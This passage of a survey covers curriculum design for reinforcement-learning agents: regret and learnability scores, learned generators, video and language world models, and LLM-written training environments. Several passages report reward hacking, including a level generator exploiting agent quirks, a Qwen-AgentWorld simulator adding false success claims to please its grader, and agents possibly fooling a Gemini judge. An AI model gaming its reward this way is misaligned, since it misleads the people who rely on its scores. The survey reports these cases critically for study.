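| Half-learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

"Best seen minus average" is correct for the first three levels and wrong for the other two. It misses the level with the most room for improvement because the student has never succeeded there. It also rates the coin-flip as highly as the half-learned maze, because a lucky win counts as proof that the student could always win, even though the coin-flip has nothing left to learn. Learnability has the same two flaws.

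More attempts would help with the unsolved level only if the student sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, all ten attempts will fail about 90% of the time, giving a score of zero when the true regret is 0.99. PAIRED can do better on this level, since its antagonist may solve it when the protagonist can't. It has no advantage on the coin-flip level, because the antagonist's best result will usually be a win while the protagonist's average will be 0.5.

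True regret is also an imperfect score, because it ranks the never-solved maze first even though a student that always fails there may learn nothing from trying. Regret measures how much a student could improve, while learnability comes closer to measuring how much it can improve now. A teacher that chooses by learnability has to rely on progress on other levels to prepare the student for the unsolved maze.

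### What the regret estimates really track

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared the scores commonly used to choose levels with the student's success rate. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to find its way to a goal. For a robot trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100% and computed the scores for each level.

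Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the robot had already mastered also got high scores. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the estimates follow success rate more than regret, and that students therefore spend much of their training on levels they can already solve. The correlations were too modest to show that the scores simply measure success.

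They suspect poor value predictions are the cause, since a robot that sees only its surroundings can't tell how hard the rest of the level is. A short calculation with the five levels supports this. Suppose all the levels look alike, so the student always predicts a return of 0.5, and set γ and λ to 1. The sum inside the positive value loss is then the actual return minus 0.5. A success contributes 0.5 and a failure zero, so the average score is half the success rate. The easy level gets 0.5, the half-learned one 0.25 and the never-solved one zero, so the teacher would prefer the level the student has already mastered.

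With accurate predictions, the same formula gives p(1−p), which is learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo would also score the easy level correctly, since it would subtract a prediction of 1 from a best return of 1 and get 0. But when the student predicts 0.5 everywhere, Maximum Monte Carlo gives 0.5 to every level the student has ever solved, so a mastered level gets the same score as a half-learned one.

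Rutherford and colleagues proposed measuring the student's success rate directly. By default, their method, Sampling For Learnability, draws 5,000 random levels, runs the student on them without training, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. The student then trains for 50 updates on an equal mix of these levels and new random ones, and the procedure repeats.

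They also tested agents more strictly than usual, on 10,000 random solvable levels rather than a few hand-designed ones. They picked out the levels on which each agent did worst, ran the agent on them again so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't count against it, and reported the average success rate.

On JaxNav with a single robot, all methods performed about equally well across the full set of levels, but learnability sampling was clearly better on the worst-case levels. With several robots, it beat the regret-based teachers, which had failed to outperform random sampling. In Minigrid, a standard set of grid worlds, most methods performed about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and learnability sampling was again better in the worst cases. It also outperformed PLR and random sampling on XLand-Minigrid, which combines grid worlds with changing rules like those of XLand.

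Another experiment suggests that the problem is with the estimates of regret, not regret itself. For the single robot, the researchers built a teacher that drew only solvable levels and scored them by 1−p, which is close to true regret. This teacher did about as well as learnability sampling. When it was also allowed to draw impossible levels, it did badly because it kept choosing them.

Learnability sampling requires test runs on thousands of levels, which take little compute in a fast simulator but could take a great deal in a slow one. It also depends on random generation to produce useful levels. Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to environments without chance, where each attempt either succeeds or fails, which excludes the coin-flip level by assumption.

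### When the highest regret cannot be reduced

Even a teacher that knows regret perfectly can keep choosing levels on which the student can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns −1. The student can do no better than guess, which earns zero on average. The best policy for either maze alone always turns toward the goal and earns 1, so the regret of guessing is 1 on both. No policy can lower the regret on one maze without raising it on the other.

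This differs from the coin-flip level in the table, where the cheese moves at random between episodes and even the best policy for that level wins only half the time. In the T-mazes, the level's parameters fix the side, and regret compares the student with a policy that always goes to that side. The same uncertainty can therefore produce zero regret or high regret, depending on whether the designer makes the side random within a level or fixes it as one of the level's parameters.

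The set of levels might also include ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret on these mazes can never exceed 0.9, so a minimax-regret teacher keeps choosing the T-mazes even if the student has hardly learned to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. The student's policy satisfies the minimax-regret objective because its worst-case regret is as low as possible, and the objective doesn't require it to improve on the remaining levels.

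Their remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), repeats the game on fewer and fewer levels. Once the student reaches minimax regret, ReMiDi sets aside the levels the teacher was using and fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on them. The teacher then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, where the student may change its behaviour only in new situations. Beukman and colleagues prove that each repetition leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never increases the worst regret on the rest.

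One experiment in the ReMiDi paper uses a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. On some levels the student can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one. On the others it has to guess, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing gives a regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a visible level is at most 2, so a PLR teacher with perfect regret scores trained the student almost entirely on guessing. That student then failed even when it could see the answer. A student trained with ReMiDi guessed just as well and also pulled the correct lever whenever it was visible.

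The researchers designed these experiments to cause stagnation, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy can do well on every level, so no regret is irreducible. They also believe that inaccurate regret estimates reduce stagnation. If so, better estimates could make it more common. ReMiDi needs information about which situations can occur on which levels. This is easy to compute in small test environments but may be impractical elsewhere.

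### Teachers since 2025

*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) adds a second score for how unfamiliar a level is. Its method, CENIE, records the situations the student has recently met and the actions it took, then fits a statistical model to this record. A level gets a high novelty score if the student's behaviour there is improbable under the model. The teacher chooses levels by both novelty and estimated regret. Unlike POET's bonus, this score measures how different a level is for the student. A maze with its floor painted another colour has new parameters, but a student that sees only walls would have the same experience in it.

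Adding CENIE to PLR improved results on seven of eight human-designed mazes, and adding it to ACCEL improved results on all eight. On mazes of 51 by 51 cells, CENIE raised PLR's success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%, about the same as ACCEL's, but hardly changed ACCEL's. Parker-Holder and colleagues had measured a 25% success rate for PLR on mazes of that size. Both teams used five training runs, so the differences between methods in these experiments are somewhat uncertain.

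In a car-racing game, Teoh and colleagues found that choosing levels partly by novelty kept the estimated regret of the stored levels the same or raised it slightly. They think this is because students predict returns badly in unfamiliar situations. The result is encouraging if bad predictions point to something worth learning, but the regret estimate may also just be less accurate in those situations. Novelty alone can't distinguish a useful level from an impossible one, since both can be unfamiliar.

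The problem of reaching an equilibrium has also seen progress. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace the generator with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set. The student and the teacher then share one objective, which the student tries to lower and the teacher tries to raise:

[sum over levels of yᵢ × scoreᵢ] + α × [entropy of y]

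Here yᵢ is the probability of choosing level i. Entropy is highest when all levels are equally likely, so α controls how far the teacher spreads its choices. Without the entropy term, the teacher could put all the probability on the highest-scoring level. The term also ensures that the teacher has exactly one best set of probabilities for any given student. If the teacher learns much faster than the student, it stays close to these probabilities, and training provably finds a policy that small adjustments would not improve by much.

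This result is an advance on theorems that assume an equilibrium, but its guarantee is weaker, because a policy that small adjustments can't improve may still be far from the best one and may fail on solvable levels. The proof also requires a fixed set of levels and a score that falls exactly as the student's return rises, which is true of regret but not of learnability. Monette and colleagues dropped several of the assumptions in their experiments because the method worked better without them.

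The practical version outperformed earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. In Minigrid, where the researchers could compute regret exactly, the version that used regret did best on the worst-case levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where they had to estimate regret, their method beat the earlier ones only when it used learnability. As in the single-robot experiment, regret works well as a score when the teacher has its exact value, and learnability is a good substitute when it doesn't.

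Success in the survival game Craftax is a matter of degree rather than yes or no, so Monette and colleagues generalised learnability. Their score is higher for levels where the student's returns vary more between attempts, and lower for levels where the average return is far from typical. Two methods that used this score beat the best earlier teacher. The score would still favour a level decided by a coin flip, where returns vary for reasons the student can't influence.

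Mead and colleagues returned to learned generators, which they consider necessary when levels are so large that random search rarely finds a useful one. Their generator, DEGen, builds a level while the student explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. It can therefore receive a reward soon after each decision, whereas PAIRED's generator receives none until the level is finished.

They also designed a new score, *Maximised Negative Advantage*, to measure missed opportunities. Suppose a student starts a maze with a predicted return of 0.3. After ten moves it sees the cheese and the prediction rises to 0.9, but then it takes a wrong turn and fails. In an environment without chance, the same ten moves would lead back to the same spot. If the predictions are right, the best possible return is therefore at least 0.9 and the regret at least 0.6. Positive value loss, with γ and λ set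 to 1, would give this attempt a score of zero because the student's actual return was lower than its prediction at every step.

The new score also depends on the predictions, so a student that is too optimistic about an impossible maze would give it a high score. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but it also excludes the solvable level in the table that the student has not yet solved, which has the highest true regret. They report that their score outperforms earlier regret estimates, and that DEGen with this score matches or beats replay methods in small environments and substantially outperforms them in large ones.

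### When the generator exploits its own score

A learned generator is also optimised, and it can earn its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. They observe that models trained by reinforcement learning are especially prone to gaming their objectives; PAIRED's generator is trained this way.

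PAIRED's reward scheme allows such an exploit. The generator and the antagonist receive the same reward, which is high whenever the antagonist does better than the protagonist, whatever the reason. Suppose the antagonist tends to turn left at a fork and the protagonist tends to turn right. A generator that always puts the cheese on the left gets a high reward without building a harder maze. The protagonist can learn to turn left, but then the generator only needs to find another difference between the two agents. The protagonist may spend a long time adjusting to such differences and learn little about mazes.

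PAIRED's main theorem requires the generator and the antagonist to cooperate. If they cooperate perfectly, they find the level where the student falls furthest short of what is possible, which is useful to train on. Networks that are still learning may settle for any advantage that is easy to find. The estimated regret can then be high because a level suits one agent's habits, and researchers can't tell this from the estimate alone.

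Replay methods are less exposed to this problem because they choose among levels that a random program produced. A bad score can make them pick the wrong levels, but nothing in the system learns to build levels that exploit it. Mead and colleagues observed that positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, which had worked reasonably well for choosing levels to replay, performed poorly when a generator learned to maximise them directly.

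## Simulators learned from video and text

The teachers described so far choose among levels of a simulator whose rules a person wrote. In Maze, for example, a line of code keeps the mouse in place when it steps into a wall. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict what tends to follow an action. Researchers can use it to create environments that would be very hard to program, such as a photorealistic forest or a working search engine, but any of its predictions can be wrong.

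### From video to a playable world

Genie 2, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2024, is a typical example. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, describe a model that learned from a large collection of videos and needs one image to start a world. It then works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. A person or an agent presses a key or moves the mouse.
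3. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, uses the compressed past frames and the action to generate the next compressed frame.
4. A decoder turns this frame back into an image for the player.
5. The new frame joins the past frames, and the process repeats from step 2.

In symbols, the network estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

where o stands for observations and a for actions. This loop contains no map and no list of objects. A wall is solid only if the network keeps generating images in which the player stops in front of it. The network also has to work out what the keys control. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the example of a robot in the woods, where the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees or clouds.

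A model can learn how actions change a world more easily from videos that come with a record of the keys pressed, but most videos lack one. The first Genie, a 2024 model that generated 2D worlds, inferred the actions instead. During training, one network receives the past frames and the next one, and picks one of a few codes to represent the change. A second network receives the past frames and the code, and has to reproduce the next frame. The code is far too small to describe a whole image, so it is most useful when it carries information that the past frames don't contain. In a platform game, that is mostly the player's move. After training, the player chooses the codes directly, and one might mean "jump" and another "left". The method works less well when other things also change unpredictably, because a code might then represent an enemy's move instead of the player's.

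Genie 3 starts from a text prompt instead of an image. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that it runs in real time at 24 frames per second and 720p, and that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. Its visual memory extends back up to one minute. Genie 2's worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, and most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

Genie 3 also can't reproduce real places with full geographic accuracy, and written text in a scene is often legible only if the prompt supplied it. Users can type in events, such as a change in the weather or a new character, but an agent can't necessarily cause them through its own actions. *Project Genie*, a later prototype, lets adult subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States create and explore their own worlds.

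### Why errors accumulate

At 24 frames per second, one minute of play takes 1,440 predictions. If each frame independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a noticeable mistake, only about 24% of one-minute sessions would have none.

In practice the mistakes aren't independent, because the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames. If it draws a door slightly too far to the left, it predicts the next frame from the misplaced door. As mistakes add up, the frames may also look less like the training videos, which makes further mistakes more likely. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this accumulation generally makes generating a world frame by frame harder than generating an entire video.

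Some of the mistakes are easy to spot. In outtakes that Parker-Holder and colleagues published for Genie 2, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing, and a character does parkour instead of snowboarding. Other mistakes would matter more to an agent in training. If a mouse returns to a junction after three minutes, which is longer than Genie 3's visual memory, the model may draw a corridor where there used to be a wall. An agent that practises in such a maze has little reason to remember the layout, since its memories are often wrong.

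World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classes Genie 3 and the company's own RTFM as "renderers", which produce images for people to look at. It reserves "simulator" for models that output the state of the world, including its geometry and physics. It argues that renderers can't be trusted to train a robot because they aim for visual plausibility. World Labs is not a neutral judge, since it builds world models commercially and considers simulators the most consequential kind. Its objection is convincing for tasks such as grasping, which depend on forces that an image doesn't show, but weaker for tasks such as walking to a visible landmark, where plausible images may be enough.

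The accuracy of a world generated by a learned simulator is hard to measure. If a user asks for an imaginary canyon, there is no real canyon to compare the result with. Researchers can check whether the canyon stays the same when the agent turns around, or whether an agent that trained there does better elsewhere. They can't rely on how much reward the agent earns inside the simulator, because it can also earn reward by exploiting the simulator's errors.

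### Rewards from outside the simulator

Since Genie 3 provides no reward, something else has to set tasks and judge the results. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, for both. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a small version of Gemini that learned to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, mostly from recordings of human players.

In SIMA 2's self-improvement process, one Gemini model proposes a task, based on the current scene, that the agent can probably achieve. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using written criteria such as whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 counts as success. The team adjusted these criteria until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 then trains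 on its scored attempts, and the process repeats. Researchers can also give the task-setting model the agent's test results to steer it towards skills the agent lacks.

The team first measured improvement in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. ASKA is a commercial game with rules written by people, not a learned simulator. The researchers replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, to see whether the agent improved at the same tasks. Scores rose steadily over rounds of training and eventually passed 50 across the whole list. On some tasks, they exceeded the scores given to recordings of human players.

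The main weakness of this result is that the 0-to-100 scores were also the training signal. They would rise if SIMA 2 got better at the game, but also if it learned to produce videos that Gemini rates too highly. Detecting success from the game's on-screen text is a more independent check. The team did this when it compared SIMA 2 with its predecessor in ASKA, and SIMA 2 did better by more than 10 percentage points. But that comparison came before any self-improvement in the game.

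The SIMA Team also ran what it describes as a qualitative test of SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent had trained only in games and research environments, but it could find its way to particular points of interest. The team also reports that SIMA 2 improved itself inside Genie 3's worlds. This goes further than the August 2025 announcement but is not yet evidence of transfer.

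Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) models a known environment, the game Minecraft, so a network can learn from recordings which situations earn reward. The policy then practises on predicted frames with predicted rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao et al., 2026) summarises this line of work as training agents entirely inside a learned model, with strong results and no direct contact with the environment while the policy learns. Researchers can then test the policy in the real game, which is not possible for a world that Genie invented.

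### Language models as simulators

Many AI agents type commands into a terminal, search the web or call other software, and receive text in return. A language model can replace that software by predicting its output. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that this requires no new kind of training, since a record of actions and responses is also a sequence of text to predict. Further training on such records improves the predictions.

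Text environments are especially useful for research because the real environment is usually available for comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used five: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (a science laboratory), TextWorld (puzzles in story form), WebShop (an imitation online shop) and StableToolBench (the use of software tools). For the first four, they recorded tens of thousands of attempts by the language model GPT-4o. They then trained two small language models to predict the environments' responses.

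They measured accuracy in two ways. For *next-state accuracy*, the model receives a real history and an action, and its prediction counts only if both the next text and the reward match exactly. This says nothing about accumulating errors, because the history is always real. For the *consistency ratio*, an agent first plays inside the world model. The researchers then replay its actions in the real environment and calculate

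consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent plays in the real environment

A consistency ratio of 1 means that plans made inside the world model work as often as plans made in the real environment. The table's first column of figures is for a large general-purpose model given only three examples. The other two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models, after training. Its consistency ratios combine results from seven agents.

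| Environment | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples (%) | Accuracy, trained Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | – |

StableToolBench has no ratio because each of its tasks takes a single turn.

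The trained model predicts TextWorld less accurately than WebShop, but plans made in its version of TextWorld work much more often. One reason is that exact matching counts a correct description of a room as an error if the wording differs. Errors in WebShop are more harmful because they often concern which products a search returns, and an agent can't buy a product that the model made up. When Li and colleagues started the simulated sessions with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

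Environments with simple rules take less data to simulate. Accuracy in the household, laboratory and puzzle environments levelled off at about 20,000 recorded attempts. In WebShop it rose until about 70,000, and in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000.

The world model in these experiments also predicts whether the agent has succeeded, and the averages hide its false predictions of success. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, succeeded 97% of the time in the real TextWorld. Inside the world model it appeared to succeed every time, but only 69% of those attempts worked when the researchers replayed them in the real game. An agent training in the world model would have been rewarded for the other 31% as well. For reinforcement learning, false successes are more worrying than a low consistency ratio, because training would reinforce them.

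The ratio also depends on the agent. In WebShop it was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the recordings, which came from GPT-4o and contained few of the aimless actions that weaker agents take. When they replaced some of GPT-4o's attempts in SciWorld with those of three other agents, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

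This matters for reinforcement learning because a student's behavior changes during training. It takes many clumsy actions at first, and later it may find strategies that no recorded agent used. A teacher that looks for unfamiliar levels would presumably make the mismatch worse.

World models can still produce useful training data. Li and colleagues trained agents to imitate 1,000 successful attempts, either from the real environment or from the world model. In SciWorld, the two sets worked about equally well, and combining them worked better than either alone. But imitation is an easier test of a simulator than reinforcement learning, because the agent copies fixed examples instead of searching for actions that earn reward.

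### A simulator for seven kinds of software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* extends the approach to terminals, software engineering, web search, tool calls, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Zuo and colleagues of the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained two language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models receive phone and computer screens as text describing the buttons and windows.

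The researchers had another language model grade each prediction against the real response, because exact matching would be too strict for such varied output. File contents must match exactly, but a timestamp only needs to be plausible. On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68 on software engineering and on tool calls but only 38 on web search, where the right answer depends on pages that keep changing. Three graders ranked the models in nearly the same order but gave different scores, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores.

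The last stage of the simulator's own training was reinforcement learning, and most of the reward came from a language model's grades. The simulator learned to add phrases claiming that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, because such phrases raised its grade. Level generators can exploit flaws in their reward in a similar way. The researchers countered this by checking some predictions with code, grading predictable content on exact matches, and hiding the simulator's reasoning from the grader.

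The finished simulator was useful for training agents, but often only with detailed instructions. For tool calls, the instructions specified the data and permissions behind each task, and when to return errors or incomplete results. Training with these instructions raised the agent's success rate on Tool Decathlon, a test with real software, from 32.4% to 36.1%, while training without them lowered it to 31.5%. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, the rate rose from 21.5% to 33.8% with the instructions and to 24.6% without them. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a simulator with too little information about the starting situation gives too noisy a training signal.

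These instructions came from real attempts by stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that had passed an automatic check. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information in those attempts about designing useful practice, and not just from the simulator's ability to predict software.

The researchers also used the simulator to create 4,000 environments modelled on OpenClaw, an agent platform absent from its training. Each environment started from a description of details such as the installed applications and files, and the researchers adapted these descriptions from a small set of real recordings. Practice in these environments raised an agent's scores from 65.4 to 69.7 on one related test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. The scores barely improved when a general Qwen model acted as the simulator, which is good evidence that the specialised training made a difference.

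### Did simulated practice beat the real thing?

The abstract of *Qwen-AgentWorld* claims that simulated training produced gains "that surpass real-environment training alone". The direct evidence comes from web search.

Zuo and colleagues built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One world included a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented phones. A program queried the database to find the correct answers, and a language model wrote questions to match. The simulator acted as the search engine. Since the answers were fixed in advance, the reward didn't depend on the simulator's judgement. The agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts were made up.

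The researchers then tested the agent on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require collecting information from the real web into a table. They measured performance with F1, which is high when the agent finds most of the correct entries and adds few wrong ones. The agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, although it had never used a real search engine during this training. A larger agent improved from 70.1 to 74.0. These gains are clear evidence of transfer, and more direct evidence than anything in the Genie 3 announcement.

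The comparison with real training is less convincing because it covers one base model, one benchmark and the first 60 training steps. A second copy of the smaller agent, trained with a live search engine, reached 45.6, while the agent trained in simulation reached 50.3. Zuo and colleagues describe simulated training as matching or slightly exceeding real training over those steps.

A bigger problem is that the two agents' search engines gave different amounts of information in the short previews under each search result. The researchers had told the simulator to "tease information without fully answering" in these previews, so the agent had to open the full page to find an answer. The live search engine's previews often contained enough information already. The agent in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent with the live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5.

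Opening more pages helps on WideSearch, which rewards complete tables, so the advantage may come from the shortened previews and not from the simulator. To test this, researchers could train another agent on the live search engine with its previews shortened in the same way. If that agent also reached 50, simulation would have no advantage beyond convenience. The fictional questions may have helped too, since a model can answer some questions about the real world from memory.

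The habit could also be a disadvantage elsewhere, because an agent that expects previews to be incomplete may waste time on pages whose previews already contain the answer.

The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that practice designed around a known weakness can help an agent more than ordinary practice in the real environment. A simulator makes such practice easy to set up, because a researcher can change how a search engine behaves by writing a sentence. Researchers still need real environments, since Qwen-AgentWorld learned from millions of interactions with them.

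The search results also suggest that a simulator can be useful without being accurate. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted real responses worst in web search, yet practice in its fictional search engine transferred well. The agent could learn to rephrase queries and compare sources as long as the invented facts were consistent. For tool calls, where a task can depend on exactly what a database contains, the agent gained little without a detailed description of the hidden data. Zuo and colleagues regard environments written in ordinary code as a complement to their simulator because code behaves predictably and allows verifiable rewards, though this works only where someone can specify the environment as a program.

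## Environments written as code by language models

Language models can write environments as ordinary code instead of simulating them. Programmers used to write this code. The agents that train in these environments are also language models, and most of them learn to use software tools.

### Why agents that use tools need state

A customer of an online shop might ask an agent to cancel an order for a blue jacket and buy a green one instead. The agent has to look up the order, cancel it, check the stock and place a new order. If it tries to cancel the first order again, it should get an error. The environment therefore needs *state*, a stored record that actions change and later responses depend on. A list of questions with correct answers can't provide this. The state is mostly files for an agent in a terminal, and might include the contents of a shopping basket for one in a browser.

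Real services keep state, but they are hard to train agents on because many have no public API and reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts that start from the same point. Hand-built copies are scarce. τ²-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, has only three environments (Wang, Xu et al., 2026, *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*). A language model can simulate more environments, but each step requires a call to a large model, whose answers may contradict earlier ones.

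The shortage has attracted a lot of money. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that major AI laboratories have considered spending over $1 billion a year on environments, and that start-ups supplying them have raised at least $100 million each.

### Agent World Model

Wang and colleagues built a pipeline called Agent World Model, in which GPT-5 writes environments from little more than a list of website names. Despite the pipeline's name, no neural network predicts how these environments respond. The pipeline has five stages:

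1. **Scenarios.** Starting from 100 popular websites, the model proposes further sites and apps. A filter keeps those where users create and change records, such as shops, and rejects those where they mostly read, such as news sites. After removing near-duplicates and limiting the most common categories, the researchers had 1,000 scenarios.
2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten tasks for each scenario, such as cancelling a particular order. These serve as the list of requirements for the software.
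3. **Database.** The model designs the tables that the tasks require and fills them with sample records, so that every task should be possible from the start.
4. **Tools.** The model first describes the tools an agent will need and then writes the code for them. Each tool reads or changes the database. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. **Verification.** For each task, the model writes code that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

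If a component crashes, the pipeline sends the error message back to the model, which gets up to five attempts to fix the component. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments.

This procedure catches code that crashes but not code that does the wrong thing. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 inspect 100 of the environments, it found bugs in 74% of them and judged that 14% of the tasks were blocked. During training, about 4% of attempts ran into an environment error.

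Because of these flaws, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each attempt using the verification code's findings and the record of the attempt. A completed task earned a reward of 1, a partly completed one 0.1, and anything else 0. A badly formatted tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1. On a test of tool use, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 after training with both the code and GPT-5, 60.0 with the code alone, and 55.5 with GPT-5 alone.

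The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now commonly used to train language models. The agent attempts the same task several times, here 16. GRPO then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the task.

To save computing power, Wang and colleagues used only 526 environments with 3,315 tasks. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on three benchmarks the environments were not designed for. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions, τ²-bench simulates conversations with customers, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

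| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| Same tasks, with GPT-5 simulating the tools | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

Agent World Model improved models of all three sizes on all three benchmarks, which is good evidence that practice with invented tools transfers to unfamiliar ones. It also beat training with GPT-5 as the simulator, although GPT-5, unlike Qwen-AgentWorld, was not specially trained for that role.

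The improvement is smaller on long tasks, which are the main reason for building environments with state. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls but by only 1.1 points on those that need the most. Part of the gain may come from learning to format tool calls correctly, since training penalized formatting errors heavily. The large relative gain on MCP-Universe amounts to about eight more tasks solved. The percentages imply a test of about 180 tasks, of which the model solved roughly 20 instead of 12.

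### Where EnvScaler and Agent-World differ

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that takes its themes from existing collections of tasks for language models and produced 191 environments. Its quality control is stricter in that it tests how the tools behave. One model makes 100 requests to each environment, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the code and judges each response. The researchers discarded environments where fewer than 85% of responses passed.

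EnvScaler breaks each task into conditions and writes a function to check each one at the end of the attempt. The reward is the share of conditions met, so an agent that meets three out of four gets 0.75, whereas Agent World Model would give it 0.1. The finer scale makes it easier to compare attempts at a hard task, but EnvScaler has no judge to correct a faulty check.

In the table, EnvScaler leads on τ²-bench but does badly on BFCLv3. Wang and colleagues suggest that its source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench. A simpler explanation is that EnvScaler's training included conversations with simulated users, which τ²-bench requires and Agent World Model leaves out. Some of EnvScaler's gains may also come from imitating a larger model's attempts before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues measured EnvScaler's scores themselves, and EnvScaler competes with their own method.

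Agent-World, which Dong and colleagues published in 2026, reports better results on τ²-bench than Agent World Model does. Liu and colleagues put the average across the three domains at 60.9 for Agent-World's 14-billion-parameter model and 37.6 for Agent World Model's. But the two teams used different versions of the test, so the gap may not reflect the quality of the environments.

### From a fixed collection to a designer that learns

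In Agent World Model's training runs, each of the three models failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of the tasks. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always solves. A fixed collection of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, just as random mazes do.

OMNI-EPIC (2024) was an early attempt at open-ended generation. A language model wrote new environments as code, and a second model judged whether each was interesting enough to keep. The judge did not learn during the process.

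SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments), the method of Liu and colleagues, trains the designer as well. One language model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. In the version that generates text games, a cycle works as follows:

1. As designer, the model reads a document and writes a game as a Python program. It can also draw on a memory of earlier games.
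2. The system runs the program briefly and discards it if it crashes.
3. The model reads the program and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions ask for the key insight but forbid the exact answer.
4. As student, the model plays the game without seeing the code, 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it.
5. GRPO updates the model in both roles. The student's reward comes from the game, and the designer's depends on how much the hint helped.

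Each set has 24 games, and the designer writes a new set after every four rounds of training. A full run of 400 rounds therefore uses about 2,400 games.

### Regret measured with a hint

Liu and colleagues define the designer's basic reward as

hint-based regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

The student with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. The method needs no second network, and the two sets of attempts differ only in the information the student has.

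The five levels used earlier to compare regret estimates show why this is attractive. Suppose a hint raises success on the half-learned maze from 0.5 to 0.9, and on the never-solved maze from 0 to 0.7. It doesn't help on the coin-flip level, because the hint is written beforehand and the door is random in each episode. The last column is explained below.

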